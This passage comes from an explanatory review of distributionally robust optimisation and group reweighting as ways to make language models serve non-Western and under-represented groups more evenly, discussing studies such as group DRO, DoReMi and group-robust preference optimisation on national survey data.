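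These two corrections can conflict, since a small group may have a high loss either because its data is noisy or because the model has learned too little about it. A developer may not be able to tell which from the numbers alone, so someone who knows the language may have to read the examples to find flaws such as those in mC4's Marathi text.

### When the model fits its training data perfectly

A model with enough parameters can often learn every training example exactly. Minimising the average training loss then also brings every group's training loss to zero, so changing the group weights makes little difference. The model can still do badly on new examples from a small group.

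Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three tasks where a shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, the model classifies birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually appear in contradictions, so the model makes mistakes when a sentence containing "never" follows from the other. A chatbot that treats English as a sign that the user is American relies on a similar shortcut.

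This table shows accuracy on the worst group, first on the training data and then on new data:

| Settings | Dataset | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% → 60.0% | 100.0% → 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% → 41.1% | 100.0% → 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% → 65.7% | 99.0% → 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% → 21.3% | 97.5% → 84.6% |
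| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4% → 37.8% | 93.4% → 86.7% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% → 66.0% | 83.3% → 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly. Group DRO hardly helped on CelebA or MultiNLI but gained 17 points on Waterbirds, although the researchers say it brought no improvement.

The remedy is regularisation, which stops the model from fitting its training data so closely. One form penalises large parameter values, and another, early stopping, ends training sooner. A regularised model can't get everything right. With average-loss training, it loses accuracy on the small group, which group DRO protects.

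The gains in the penalty rows are inflated, because the penalty made average-loss training much worse for the smallest groups. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each method, group DRO still produced large gains in the worst group's accuracy, from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI.

Fixed weights have the same problem. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class counting up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights had a clear effect on how often the network answered "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data they no longer did. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained a small language model to recognise paraphrases.

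A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of weighting in the image experiments, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. A group's influence therefore depends on the size of the penalty as well as the weight developers give the group, and there is no simple rule for setting the two together. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found, in a smaller set of experiments, that the effect of weights fades as training continues.

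Zhai and colleagues explain mathematically why this happens. They consider any method that trains on a weighted average of the examples' losses, including methods such as group DRO that change the weights as they go. For a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss, the argument has three steps:

1. Every update moves the parameters by some combination of the training inputs, whatever the weights are.
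2. Among all the parameter values that such moves can reach, exactly one fits every example perfectly, provided that no input is a combination of the others.
3. If training continues until the loss is zero, every method must therefore end at that same point.

They demonstrate this with six images of handwritten digits and a model with 784 parameters. Average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They extend the result to extremely wide neural networks and show that weak regularisation doesn't help. If the regularised model can still reduce its training loss below a small number ε, its predictions differ from those of the ordinary model by at most roughly √ε. Regularisation must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before reweighting can change the predictions much.

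This theory assumes that training continues indefinitely, so it does not cover early stopping. But Zhai and colleagues cite large comparisons on real tasks in which robust methods rarely beat average-loss training, even with early stopping. They suggest collecting more data, starting from a better pretrained model or changing the loss function.

This problem should be less serious when no model can fit the data perfectly. In the yes-or-no example, the loss cannot reach zero because people in the same group answer the same question differently. Much ordinary text is unpredictable in the same way, and Sagawa and colleagues note that generating text involves natural trade-offs between groups. The risk is greater in fine-tuning, where a model may train on the same few thousand examples many times, and when developers repeat a small language's text often enough for the model to memorise it.

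### When robust training gives the ordinary answer

DRO can also choose the same model as average-loss training when the ambiguity set is too flexible. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. Their result covers ambiguity sets that, like Hashimoto and colleagues' set, ignore groups and include every distribution within a certain distance of the training data.

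Suppose group B makes up 10% of a population. One classifier makes errors on 5% of all examples, all of them in B, so it fails on half of that group. A second makes errors on 8% of each group. On the 20% of examples where each classifier does worst, the first has an error rate of 25% (5/20) and the second has 40% (8/20). The first classifier therefore scores better on the robust measure, as it does on the ordinary average.

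This happens because every error counts the same, whichever group it affects. The worst distribution makes the errors more common, so the classifier with the fewest errors overall also has the lowest worst-case error rate. Group DRO would instead compare the classifiers' worst-group error rates, 50% and 8%, and choose the second classifier.

Developers usually train classifiers with a smoother loss, such as the log loss, so the proof doesn't apply directly, but Hu and colleagues show that the problem largely remains. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, robust training still leads to the most accurate classifier for the training distribution. With limited data, it can behave like average-loss training with a steeper loss function, which makes it more sensitive to outliers.

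The theorem concerns only the model's final answer, so the probabilities can still change. In the yes-or-no example, training on the worst-off fraction lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.75 to 0.50, but never below that, so "no" never becomes the more likely answer.

The solution is to restrict how the distribution can change, for example by allowing only the proportions of known groups to vary. Hu and colleagues tested this on census data by training models to predict whether a person had a high income, with the two income classes as the groups. Under the worst allowed shift in class proportions, average-loss training and unrestricted DRO both had an error rate of 30.4%, while DRO restricted to group shifts had an error rate of 19.1%. On the original mixture, however, the restricted version had an error rate of 18.7%, compared with 15.3% for average-loss training.

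These results give developers a strong reason to define groups, even though Hashimoto and colleagues' method works without them. The results don't show which groups to choose. A model trained with countries as its groups could still perform poorly for a religious minority within each country, because the problem the theorem describes would recur there.

### DRO as a search for weights

DRO and targeted sampling are closely related. Słowik and Bottou prove that, for a finite set of groups with smooth losses, every solution DRO finds is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of those groups. A stationary point is one where small changes to the parameters have no first-order effect on the loss, as at the bottom of a valley.

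For convex losses, every stationary point is a minimum, so ordinary training on that mixture gives the DRO solution. The yes-or-no example has a convex loss, so weights of 40% and 60% reproduced the answer of 0.50. A developer who knew those weights in advance could have sampled the data in those proportions instead of using DRO.

The equivalence is weaker for neural networks, because a stationary point can also be a local maximum. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every weighting gives a worst loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou suspect that such cases are rare in very large networks, but say this needs more evidence.

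If the two approaches are so similar, simple sampling might do almost as well. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with equal sampling, which draws the same number of examples from every group on average:

| Dataset | Worst group: average loss | Worst group: equal sampling | Worst group: group DRO | All examples: average loss | All examples: equal sampling | All examples: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
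| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement for the worst group. On MultiNLI, the only text task, equal sampling did slightly worse than average-loss training, apparently because it overemphasised a rare group. DRO's practical advantage is that it searches for suitable weights during training, so the developer doesn't have to guess them, for example by giving every group an equal share.

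Finding better weights, like repeating data, adds no new information about a group. If the training texts contain little about a group, DRO might keep increasing its weight because its loss stays high, making the model perform worse on the other groups.

The solution also depends on the reference values the developer subtracts. In the yes-or-no example, subtracting the lowest possible losses changed the answer from 0.50 to 0.555 without any change in the data. Słowik and Bottou argue that DRO therefore moves part of the fairness problem into the choice of these values, since they determine what counts as acceptable performance for each group. They recommend this procedure:

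1. Identify the groups at risk.
2. Find the best performance that the chosen kind of model can reach on each group separately.
3. Decide whether those results are acceptable. If not, improve the data or the model before using DRO.
4. Use DRO to train one model that is not much worse for any group than its separate model.
5. Release the system on a trial basis, examine the examples with the lowest accuracy for signs of a group you missed, and repeat the process if you find one.

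The third step matters most for groups with little data. If the best available Hausa model is poor, a shared model that matches it will also be poor, although its excess loss will be zero. The second step takes a lot of compute for large language models, since covering 50 countries could mean training 50 extra models. A reference that needs less compute, such as a smaller model trained on all the data, would make the procedure more practical but the excess losses less accurate.

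### When the training data misrepresents a group

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of groups, but it assumes that each group's training examples represent that group well, which is often untrue for small groups. If a developer's Nigerian examples come mostly from graduates in Lagos, increasing the weight of those examples may do little to improve the model's performance for farmers in Kano.

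Two papers from 2025 extend the ambiguity set to allow for this. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) let the group proportions vary freely, as group DRO does, and also let each group's distribution move a limited distance. They measure that distance in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers from which its last layer calculates an answer. The limit is ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of examples in the group, so smaller groups can move further. With ε = 1, a group of 100 examples could move by up to 0.1 and a group of 10,000 by up to 0.01.

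Their algorithm adds one step to group DRO. Before calculating the loss for an example, it shifts the model's internal representation of that example in the direction that increases the loss, up to the allowed distance. It then uses the higher loss to update the group weights and the parameters as usual. The model therefore trains on slightly harder versions of its training examples, especially those from small groups.

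To test this, Jo and colleagues changed CelebA so that the blond men in the training data never wore glasses and those in the test data always did. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst group fell from 89.3% on the original version to 59.8% on the changed one. The new method's accuracy fell less, from 90.4% to 72.1%, though its average accuracy on the changed version was about one point lower than group DRO's. On Waterbirds, where the bird species changed between training and testing, the new method's advantage was only two points.

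In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach, but penalise large changes to an example instead of strictly limiting them. They predicted incomes from census data, using different mixes of education levels for training and testing. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy on the worst of six groups was 61% with their method and 56% with group DRO. The reported spreads were about 6 and 4 points, so the ranges overlap and the improvement is uncertain.

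These methods suit some cultural gaps better than others. Jo and colleagues allow an example's representation to shift but assume that its correct answer stays the same. That makes sense for classifying hair colour in photographs, because a man's hair is still blond when he puts on glasses. But if farmers in Kano and graduates in Lagos give different answers about whether most people can be trusted, the extra margin offers no protection, and the developer would have to collect answers from the farmers.

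## What has robust optimisation achieved in language models?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) has improved language models on neglected topics and languages, but usually only when researchers reduced its focus on the worst-performing group or used it just to choose how much of each kind of text to train on. The most direct test on national groups also reported a benefit for the worst-served countries, but the experiment was small and included no Western country.

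### Restaurant reviews among the news

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) studied how well a language model handles a topic that makes up a small part of its training data in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They trained a model on 500,000 sentences from restaurant reviews and measured its perplexity on new reviews. Perplexity is e raised to the mean log loss, so a perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

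A language model trained on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on review text. When the researchers added nine times as many sentences from news reports to the training data, its perplexity on review text rose to 43. The training data still included all the reviews, but the news now dominated the average loss.

To counter this, they sorted the sentences automatically into ten topics and trained the model to minimise its loss on the worst mixture of topics, the one where that loss is highest. No topic's share of the mixture could exceed 1/α times its share of the training data. Suppose α is 0.2 and three topics make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, with losses of 6, 4 and 3. The worst mixture is then 50% the first topic, which is its maximum (10% / 0.2), and 50% the second, with none of the third.

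They also used excess loss, which subtracts the loss of a very simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. This method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with average-loss training, undoing about half the damage. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

Both the topics and the simple reference model mattered. Perplexity rose above 80 when the topics were removed, because the worst-case sentences could then all be badly formed. Training without the reference model concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews.

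The gains may not have extended to every kind of review. In the six examples Oren and colleagues give, the robust model did better on typical sentences, such as "it tastes the way food should taste!", while the ordinary model did better on reviews that mentioned an accident or an address. Six sentences are too few to establish a pattern, but if the same thing happened with cultures, a model could improve on the most typical texts about a country and get worse on less typical ones.

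### Translating four languages

Multilingual translation is closer to the problem of cultural groups, because the groups are languages with very different amounts of data. Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained a single model to translate German, French, Tamil and Turkish into English. They scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100:

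| Training method | German (50% of data) | French (36%) | Tamil (10%) | Turkish (4%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 29.98 | 30.32 | 15.81 | 19.85 | 23.99 |
| Temperature sampling (α = 0.2) | 29.25 | 31.60 | 16.31 | 21.89 | 24.76 |
| Plain group DRO | 26.72 | 29.13 | 15.78 | 21.89 | 23.38 |
| Modified DRO | 29.67 | 31.75 | 16.48 | 22.33 | 25.06 |

Plain group DRO had the lowest average of the four. It did no better than temperature sampling in Turkish and scored about 2.5 points lower in both German and French.

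Zhou and colleagues give an example of the problem. One model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three languages, and another has a loss of 1.0 on all three. Group DRO ranks the second model higher because its worst loss is slightly lower, although the first is far better on two of the languages.

They therefore allowed only mixtures within a certain distance of the training shares. Under that limit, the worst-case losses in the example are 0.64 and 1.0, so the first model is better. They also drew a new sample of the data in the worst-case proportions for each training pass, instead of multiplying the losses by the weights.

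Limiting the mixtures raised the average score from 23.38 to 24.57, and resampling raised it to 25.06. DRO scored higher than temperature sampling only with both changes, and by just 0.3 points. The margin was 0.4 points for translation from English into the four languages.

DRO's weights also reflected factors other than the amount of data. In a second experiment, with eight languages, Korean had the most data but kept gaining weight, apparently because it differs so much from English. Hindi had little data, so temperature sampling would have favoured it throughout, but DRO reduced its weight after its loss fell quickly.

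The researchers subtracted a reference loss for each language, and the results depended on how they trained the reference model. In one dataset, the smallest languages had only a few thousand sentences. Training the reference model on nearly equal shares repeated these sentences so often that the model memorised them, which made its loss unrealistically low. The main model then seemed to do badly on those languages, so DRO gave them too much weight. The average score for translation from English fell from 22.21 to 21.37, slightly below the 21.46 achieved with natural shares.

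### Using DRO to choose a data mixture

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used DRO to choose the data for a large model without training that model robustly. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the dataset's default mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, treating each source of text as a group and measuring its excess loss over the reference model. Record the group weights throughout.
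3. Discard both small models, and train the large model in the ordinary way on data drawn in proportion to the average weights.

They tested this on the Pile, a public dataset with 22 sources, including web pages, books and medical articles. The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion. The new mixture raised the large model's average accuracy on five language tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the default mixture. With the new mixture, the large model matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

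The large model's loss fell on all 22 sources, even those that lost most of their share of the data, such as full-text medical articles, which went from 10.7% to 0.5%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of text that is very easy or very hard to predict, and learns more useful things from text in between.

These gains are large, but DoReMi grouped its training data by source, not by culture. General web text rose from 11% of the data to 61%, and many researchers suspect this kind of text of causing the Western lean. The excess loss on web text doesn't show whose customs the text describes, so there is no particular reason to expect DoReMi to reduce that lean. A developer who wanted DoReMi to help Nigerian users would first have to label the text by country or community.

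The models trained with group DRO were less successful. At 1 billion parameters, the group DRO model was worse than an ordinary model on all 22 sources, with an average log loss of 2.02 against 1.87. An ordinary model trained on the mixture produced by group DRO had a loss of 1.83. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying each source's loss by a weight works less well than resampling the data, which fits the results in translation.

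The mixture also depended on the size of the small models. With 280 million parameters, DRO gave the largest increase to general web pages, but with 1 billion it favoured a different collection of web text. On another dataset with only eight sources, the first mixture DRO found did about as well as equal shares of each source. A second round, using a reference model trained on that first mixture, produced a mixture that did about as well as one other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

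### Is simple balancing just as good?

Drawing the same amount of data from every source is a strong baseline for any method that learns a mixture. *Aioli* (2024) compared several earlier methods with this baseline, called stratified sampling, on six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million parameters. The earlier methods needed extra training runs, but they did worse than the baseline on at least one dataset, by up to 6.9 perplexity points.

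A new method in the same paper adjusts the shares during training. It beat equal shares on all six datasets, but by only 0.27 points on average. It was more useful for correcting shares learned in a shorter trial run, improving perplexity in 28 of 30 cases, by an average of 1.2 points. A mixture that suits a short run may therefore be a poor choice for a longer one.

For classification, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that discarding examples from larger groups, or giving more weight to smaller ones, matched the best specialised methods on common benchmarks. Both approaches also trained faster and had no extra settings to tune.

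This result favours equal sampling more than Sagawa and colleagues' comparison did, in which equal sampling came close to group DRO on images but not on text. Either way, a study that compares DRO only with average-loss training can't show that a developer needs DRO, because equal sampling might work as well.

Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter more for choosing which trained model to keep than for training. This could make labelling much cheaper. A developer might train several models without country labels, then label a smaller set of test examples and keep the model that does best for its worst-served country.

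### Group DRO on people's preferences

In post-training, developers can apply DRO to people's judgements of answers. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does this by adapting direct preference optimisation (DPO). The paper calls its method GRPO, but that abbreviation usually means group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a "group" is a set of answers to the same prompt rather than a group of people.

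Each training example for DPO has a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to an answer, and π_ref(y | x) for the probability from a fixed copy of the model made before this training. DPO first calculates how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer:

h = ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

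The loss for a set of examples D is then:

L_DPO(π, D) = mean of −ln σ(β × h)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant that controls how close the model stays to the original. Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 20% and the rejected one 40%, and training swaps these figures. Then h = ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39. If β is 1, σ is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22, down from 0.69 before training.

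Ordinary DPO averages this loss over everyone's preferences. The robust version minimises the loss of the worst-off group, where D_g contains the preferences of group g:

min_π max_g L_DPO(π, D_g)

The algorithm is group DRO with one change. It draws examples from the whole dataset instead of choosing every group equally often, and multiplies each loss by N / N_g, where N is the total number of examples and N_g is the number from group g. The weight update for an example from group g, with η again the step size, is:

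new w_g = w_g × exp(η × (N / N_g) × loss)

The algorithm then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the model in proportion to w_g × N / N_g.

The factor N / N_g stops a group from gaining influence just because it has more examples. In the researchers' main experiment, the factor was 8.2 for China and 3.6 for Japan. Japanese examples came up 2.3 times as often as Chinese ones, and the factor offset this by making each Chinese example count 2.3 times as much.

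Ramesh and colleagues prove the same kind of 1/√T bound for this algorithm as Sagawa and colleagues did for group DRO. It again requires a convex loss, which DPO has when developers train only the model's last layer. They also describe a softer objective for cases where focusing on the worst group would hurt everyone else too much:

(1 − χ) × weighted average of the group losses + χ × worst group's loss

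Setting χ to 0 gives average-loss training with chosen group weights, and setting it to 1 gives group DRO. The researchers leave open how to choose a value in between.

### The five-country experiment

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on national groups using Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and survey answers from the GlobalOpinionQA dataset. They chose Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each item, they treated the country's most popular option as the preferred answer and another option, chosen at random, as the rejected one.

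Each prompt named the country whose opinion the model should give, so the model could learn one answer for Egypt and another for Japan. This avoided the conflict in the earlier yes-or-no example. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether robust weights help a model learn different countries' answers more evenly.

For this experiment, the researchers replaced the DPO loss with that of identity preference optimisation (IPO):

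L_IPO = mean of (h − 1/(2β))²

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, which can push the rejected answer's probability towards zero. IPO instead gives h a finite target. But the researchers set β to 0.01, which made the target 50, and to reach it a model must still favour the preferred answer over the rejected one with near certainty.

Across five random seeds, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the worst-off country. It also narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served countries. It did this by giving more weight to the second and fifth groups, on which the model was least accurate before preference training.

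If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, the second and fifth were Egypt and Japan. Japan had more data than any other country, so giving smaller groups more weight would have reduced its influence. This is the best reason from the experiment to base the weights on losses instead of group sizes.

Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with weighting by group size only in artificial experiments with two groups and 300 preference pairs, not on the survey data. When the groups differed only in size, the robust method was slightly better. Its advantage was larger when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In some versions of the experiment, robust IPO overfitted and led to worse answers for the worst-off group than ordinary IPO did.

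The researchers acknowledge that their method offers little benefit when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. A developer would therefore need to measure the model's loss on each country's data before deciding whether to use it.

Part of the gain on the survey data could also come from tuning. The researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training, when loss on held-back data stopped improving. They tracked the worst country's loss for the robust method but the average loss for ordinary IPO. Idrissi and colleagues' results suggest that such choices can matter a lot. A fairer test would have used the worst country's loss for both methods.

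The test set was also small. The researchers held back 10% of the items for testing, about 31 for China and 71 for Japan, so a single item could change China's accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

Without a Western country, even a larger test of this kind couldn't show whether the method narrows the gap between Western and other groups, or whether it makes the model worse for Western users. A model could become equally accurate for Egypt and Japan while remaining much more accurate for the United States.

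Accuracy here also meant only ranking a country's most popular survey option above another option. Suppose 45% of Nigerians choose one answer, 40% a second and 15% a third. A model that always gives the first answer gets a perfect score, although most Nigerians choose something else. The test doesn't measure whether the model would give a Nigerian user better advice or write a more accurate story about Lagos.

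### Protecting against more than group shares

Later methods also protect against changes within groups, or do not use groups at all. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces two versions of DPO, WDPO and KLDPO, that guard against changes in the whole distribution of preferences. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance to limit how far examples can move, and KLDPO uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to limit how much their probabilities can change.

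Both methods did better than DPO when the reward that scored the final answers differed from the one behind the training preferences. For a simplified kind of model, the paper also proves that the error in the estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Because these methods don't use group labels, they can't be set to favour a particular country.

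Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three kinds of protection. Their method allows for changes in the groups' shares, in the prompts people write and in which answers they prefer. For the prompts, it slightly shifts the model's internal representation during training, much as Jo and colleagues' method does. For the preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction ρ of the judgements in a group could be reversed, which turns the loss for one example into:

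−ln σ(m) + ρ × max(m, 0)

Here m is β × h from the DPO formula. The second term penalises overconfidence in the preferred answer. If ρ is below 0.5, the loss is lowest at m = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.1, for example, m is 2.2 and σ(m) is 0.9, so training stops raising the estimated probability that the preferred answer is better once it reaches 90%, whereas ordinary DPO would keep raising it towards 100%.

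This could be useful for cultural data, because people in the same country disagree. But each group has only one value of ρ, so the method can't distinguish a question that nearly all Egyptians agree on from one that divides them evenly.

The tests used two small models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and text that expresses emotions. The six groups were clusters of similar prompts and answers that an algorithm found, not groups of people. The researchers then changed the clusters' shares between training and testing. These were the accuracies on the worst group:

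| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.15% | 83.44% |
| Group protection only | 76.76% | 83.39% |
| WDPO | 78.90% | 80.86% |

Group protection alone barely changed the result, even though it should handle this kind of shift best. In Qwen, protecting against prompt changes alone raised worst-group accuracy to 80.43%, and combining all three protections raised it to 81.65%. Making the model less sensitive to small changes in a prompt therefore helped far more than changing the group weights. WDPO's results also varied, with a gain of almost 3 points in one model and a loss of more than 2 in the other.

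Group weights might matter more for countries, if some countries' preferences are much harder to learn than others'. But Jian and Yang also prove an error bound that shrinks in proportion to n_min^(−1/4), where n_min is the number of examples in the smallest group. If that group were China, with the 309 items from the five-country dataset, halving the bound would take about 4,900 Chinese items. More data from Japan wouldn't lower it at that rate. The actual error could be well below the bound, but robust training doesn't remove the need to collect data.

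### Stereotypes in older models

*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) used DRO against stereotypes about gender, race and religion in BERT and three related models, which fill in missing words and aren't designed for conversation. Its method, RobustDebias, uses a small neural network to group the training sentences, gives more weight to rare kinds of bias, and then trains on the highest-loss examples in each group.

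One of their tests counts how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. A score of 50% means no preference either way:

| Model | Average-loss training | Group DRO | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.15% | 59.75% | 52.25% |
| RoBERTa | 65.13% | 58.61% | 54.91% |
| DistilBERT | 59.15% | 58.76% | 53.78% |
| ALBERT | 62.35% | 60.59% | 55.92% |

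RobustDebias came closest to 50% in all four models. The results for group DRO are harder to interpret, because the paper's formula multiplies each group's mean loss by that group's share of the batch. The sum of these is the ordinary average loss, so group DRO should be the same as ordinary training. Either the researchers' code differs from the formula, or the 6.5-point difference between the two methods in RoBERTa comes from chance or other training details.

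Gandhi and colleagues trained each model only once per method, so they can't show how much the scores vary by chance. One of their three training sets included 28,993 sentences about nationality, but they did not test for nationality bias. Their results are a reason to try similar methods on national stereotypes, but very little evidence that those methods would work in a current chatbot.

### What a test on culture would need

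None of these experiments tests whether DRO reduces Western-centric bias in a model's ordinary answers. To test this directly, researchers would train four versions of one base model on preferences from both Western and non-Western countries: one with average loss, one with equal sampling, one with weights based on group size, and one with group DRO. They would tune all four by the same measure and repeat each training run with several random seeds.

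The researchers should also test the original model with the country named in the prompt, since this matched or beat several targeted datasets in earlier comparisons. To be worthwhile, robust training would have to do better than naming the country, or help users who don't say where they live. To test this, the researchers would need to run every version with and without the country in the prompt.

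People from each country could then judge complete answers to everyday requests, including some on subjects missing from the training data. Results for every country, not just the worst-off one, would show which countries got worse answers as a result of any improvement elsewhere. Results for smaller communities within each country would show whether the gains reached people whose views differ from the national majority's.

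Researchers could already use Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset to compare DRO with simple balancing across Western and non-Western countries. They would have to collect new judgements for Africa and the Middle East, which the dataset leaves out.

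## Which groups should count, and what does fairness to them require?

Before a developer can collect more data from a group, or protect it with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), somebody has to decide which groups count and what a good result for them would be. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hershcovich and colleagues recommended both remedies in 2022 to stop dominant groups from shaping how models generalise about culture. Depending on which groups are chosen and how a good result is defined, the same model can be judged fair or unfair.

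### Countries as a stand-in for cultures

Researchers often use countries as their groups, partly because surveys report results by country. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviewed 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 36% used nationality to separate cultures, and in 28% the researchers admitted that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group.

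AlKhamissi and Xiao's team criticise six cultural tests for treating nations as cultures. SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. LLM-GLOBE equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture", which leaves out Arabic speakers elsewhere. Six may be an undercount, because the team's list omits NormAd, which tests etiquette country by country.

Country labels can also misdirect group DRO, which averages the loss within each group and trains for the group with the highest average. Suppose that 80% of country C's people belong to a majority with a mean loss of 0.5, and 20% belong to a minority with a mean loss of 1.5. The mean loss for C is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7. If everyone in country D has a loss of 0.8, group DRO will focus on D, and C's minority, whom the model serves worst, will get no extra help.

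Migration and shared languages also complicate grouping people by country or language. A Turkish-speaking family in Berlin would be grouped with Germany by country and with Turkey by language, and may not fit either group's data well. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman note that websites offering a "Spanish" version rarely let users choose a regional variety. Similarly, if a developer treats Spanish as one group, the countries that supply the most Spanish text will dominate it.

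Smaller groups would hide fewer differences among their members, but they need more data. Splitting 50 countries by sex, three age bands and three religions would produce 900 groups, so the 1,500 participants in the PRISM dataset would supply fewer than two people per group on average. With so few examples, a group could have the highest loss by chance and receive most of the weight in DRO.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman suggest choosing groups to suit the application. For a healthcare chatbot, for example, differences in medical knowledge may matter more than nationality. This is sensible for a product with known users, but less helpful in pretraining, when the developer doesn't know how people will use the model. AlKhamissi and Xiao's team would keep nationality as one category among several and ask communities which others matter. A developer could follow part of that advice with little extra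 work by training with one set of groups and then testing the model on others, such as religions or levels of schooling.

The developer also has to decide which texts represent a group. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman argue that text describing a culture mainly records what its writers believe about that culture. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and sports-loving. That image comes from the city's industrial past, although many residents now work in healthcare or universities. Collecting more text about Nigeria could therefore reinforce outsiders' stereotypes of Nigerians.

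They go further and claim that models can learn only stereotypes from such text. That seems too strong, since a Nigerian's account of her own breakfast is also evidence of what Nigerians eat. But their claim is a good reason to record who wrote a text as well as which place it describes.

### Disagreement inside a group

Even a well-chosen group contains people who disagree. AlKhamissi and Xiao's team found that six of the tests they examined treat the majority's judgement as the correct answer. Similarly, Ramesh and colleagues used each country's most popular survey option as the preferred answer in their five-country experiment.

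Recording everyone's preferences doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose that 60% of a country's people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 40% prefer the reverse, and the training data includes both views in those proportions. The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is then:

−0.6 ln σ(βh) − 0.4 ln σ(−βh)

As before, h measures how far training has moved the model towards answer 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its original version. The loss is lowest when σ(βh) = 0.6, which gives h = ln(1.5)/β. If the model originally gave both answers the same probability, the odds in favour of answer 1 become:

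e^h = 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, which matches the 60:40 split among people. With β = 0.1, a common setting, they are about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer 1 about 98% of the time and the 40% minority's answer only about 2% of the time, even though the data represented that minority accurately.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, designed Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) to preserve the spread of views. The model first chooses a belief, b, such as "the European Union is doing a very bad job on climate change", and then writes an answer that expresses it:

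P(answer | question) = Σ_b P(b | question) × P(answer | question, b)

The training loss has two main parts. One penalises differences between the probability the model gives to each belief and the share of people who hold it. The other is the DPO loss, conditioned on the belief. An answer praising the European Union therefore ranks above a critical one when the belief is favourable and below it when it is not, so the two preferences no longer conflict.

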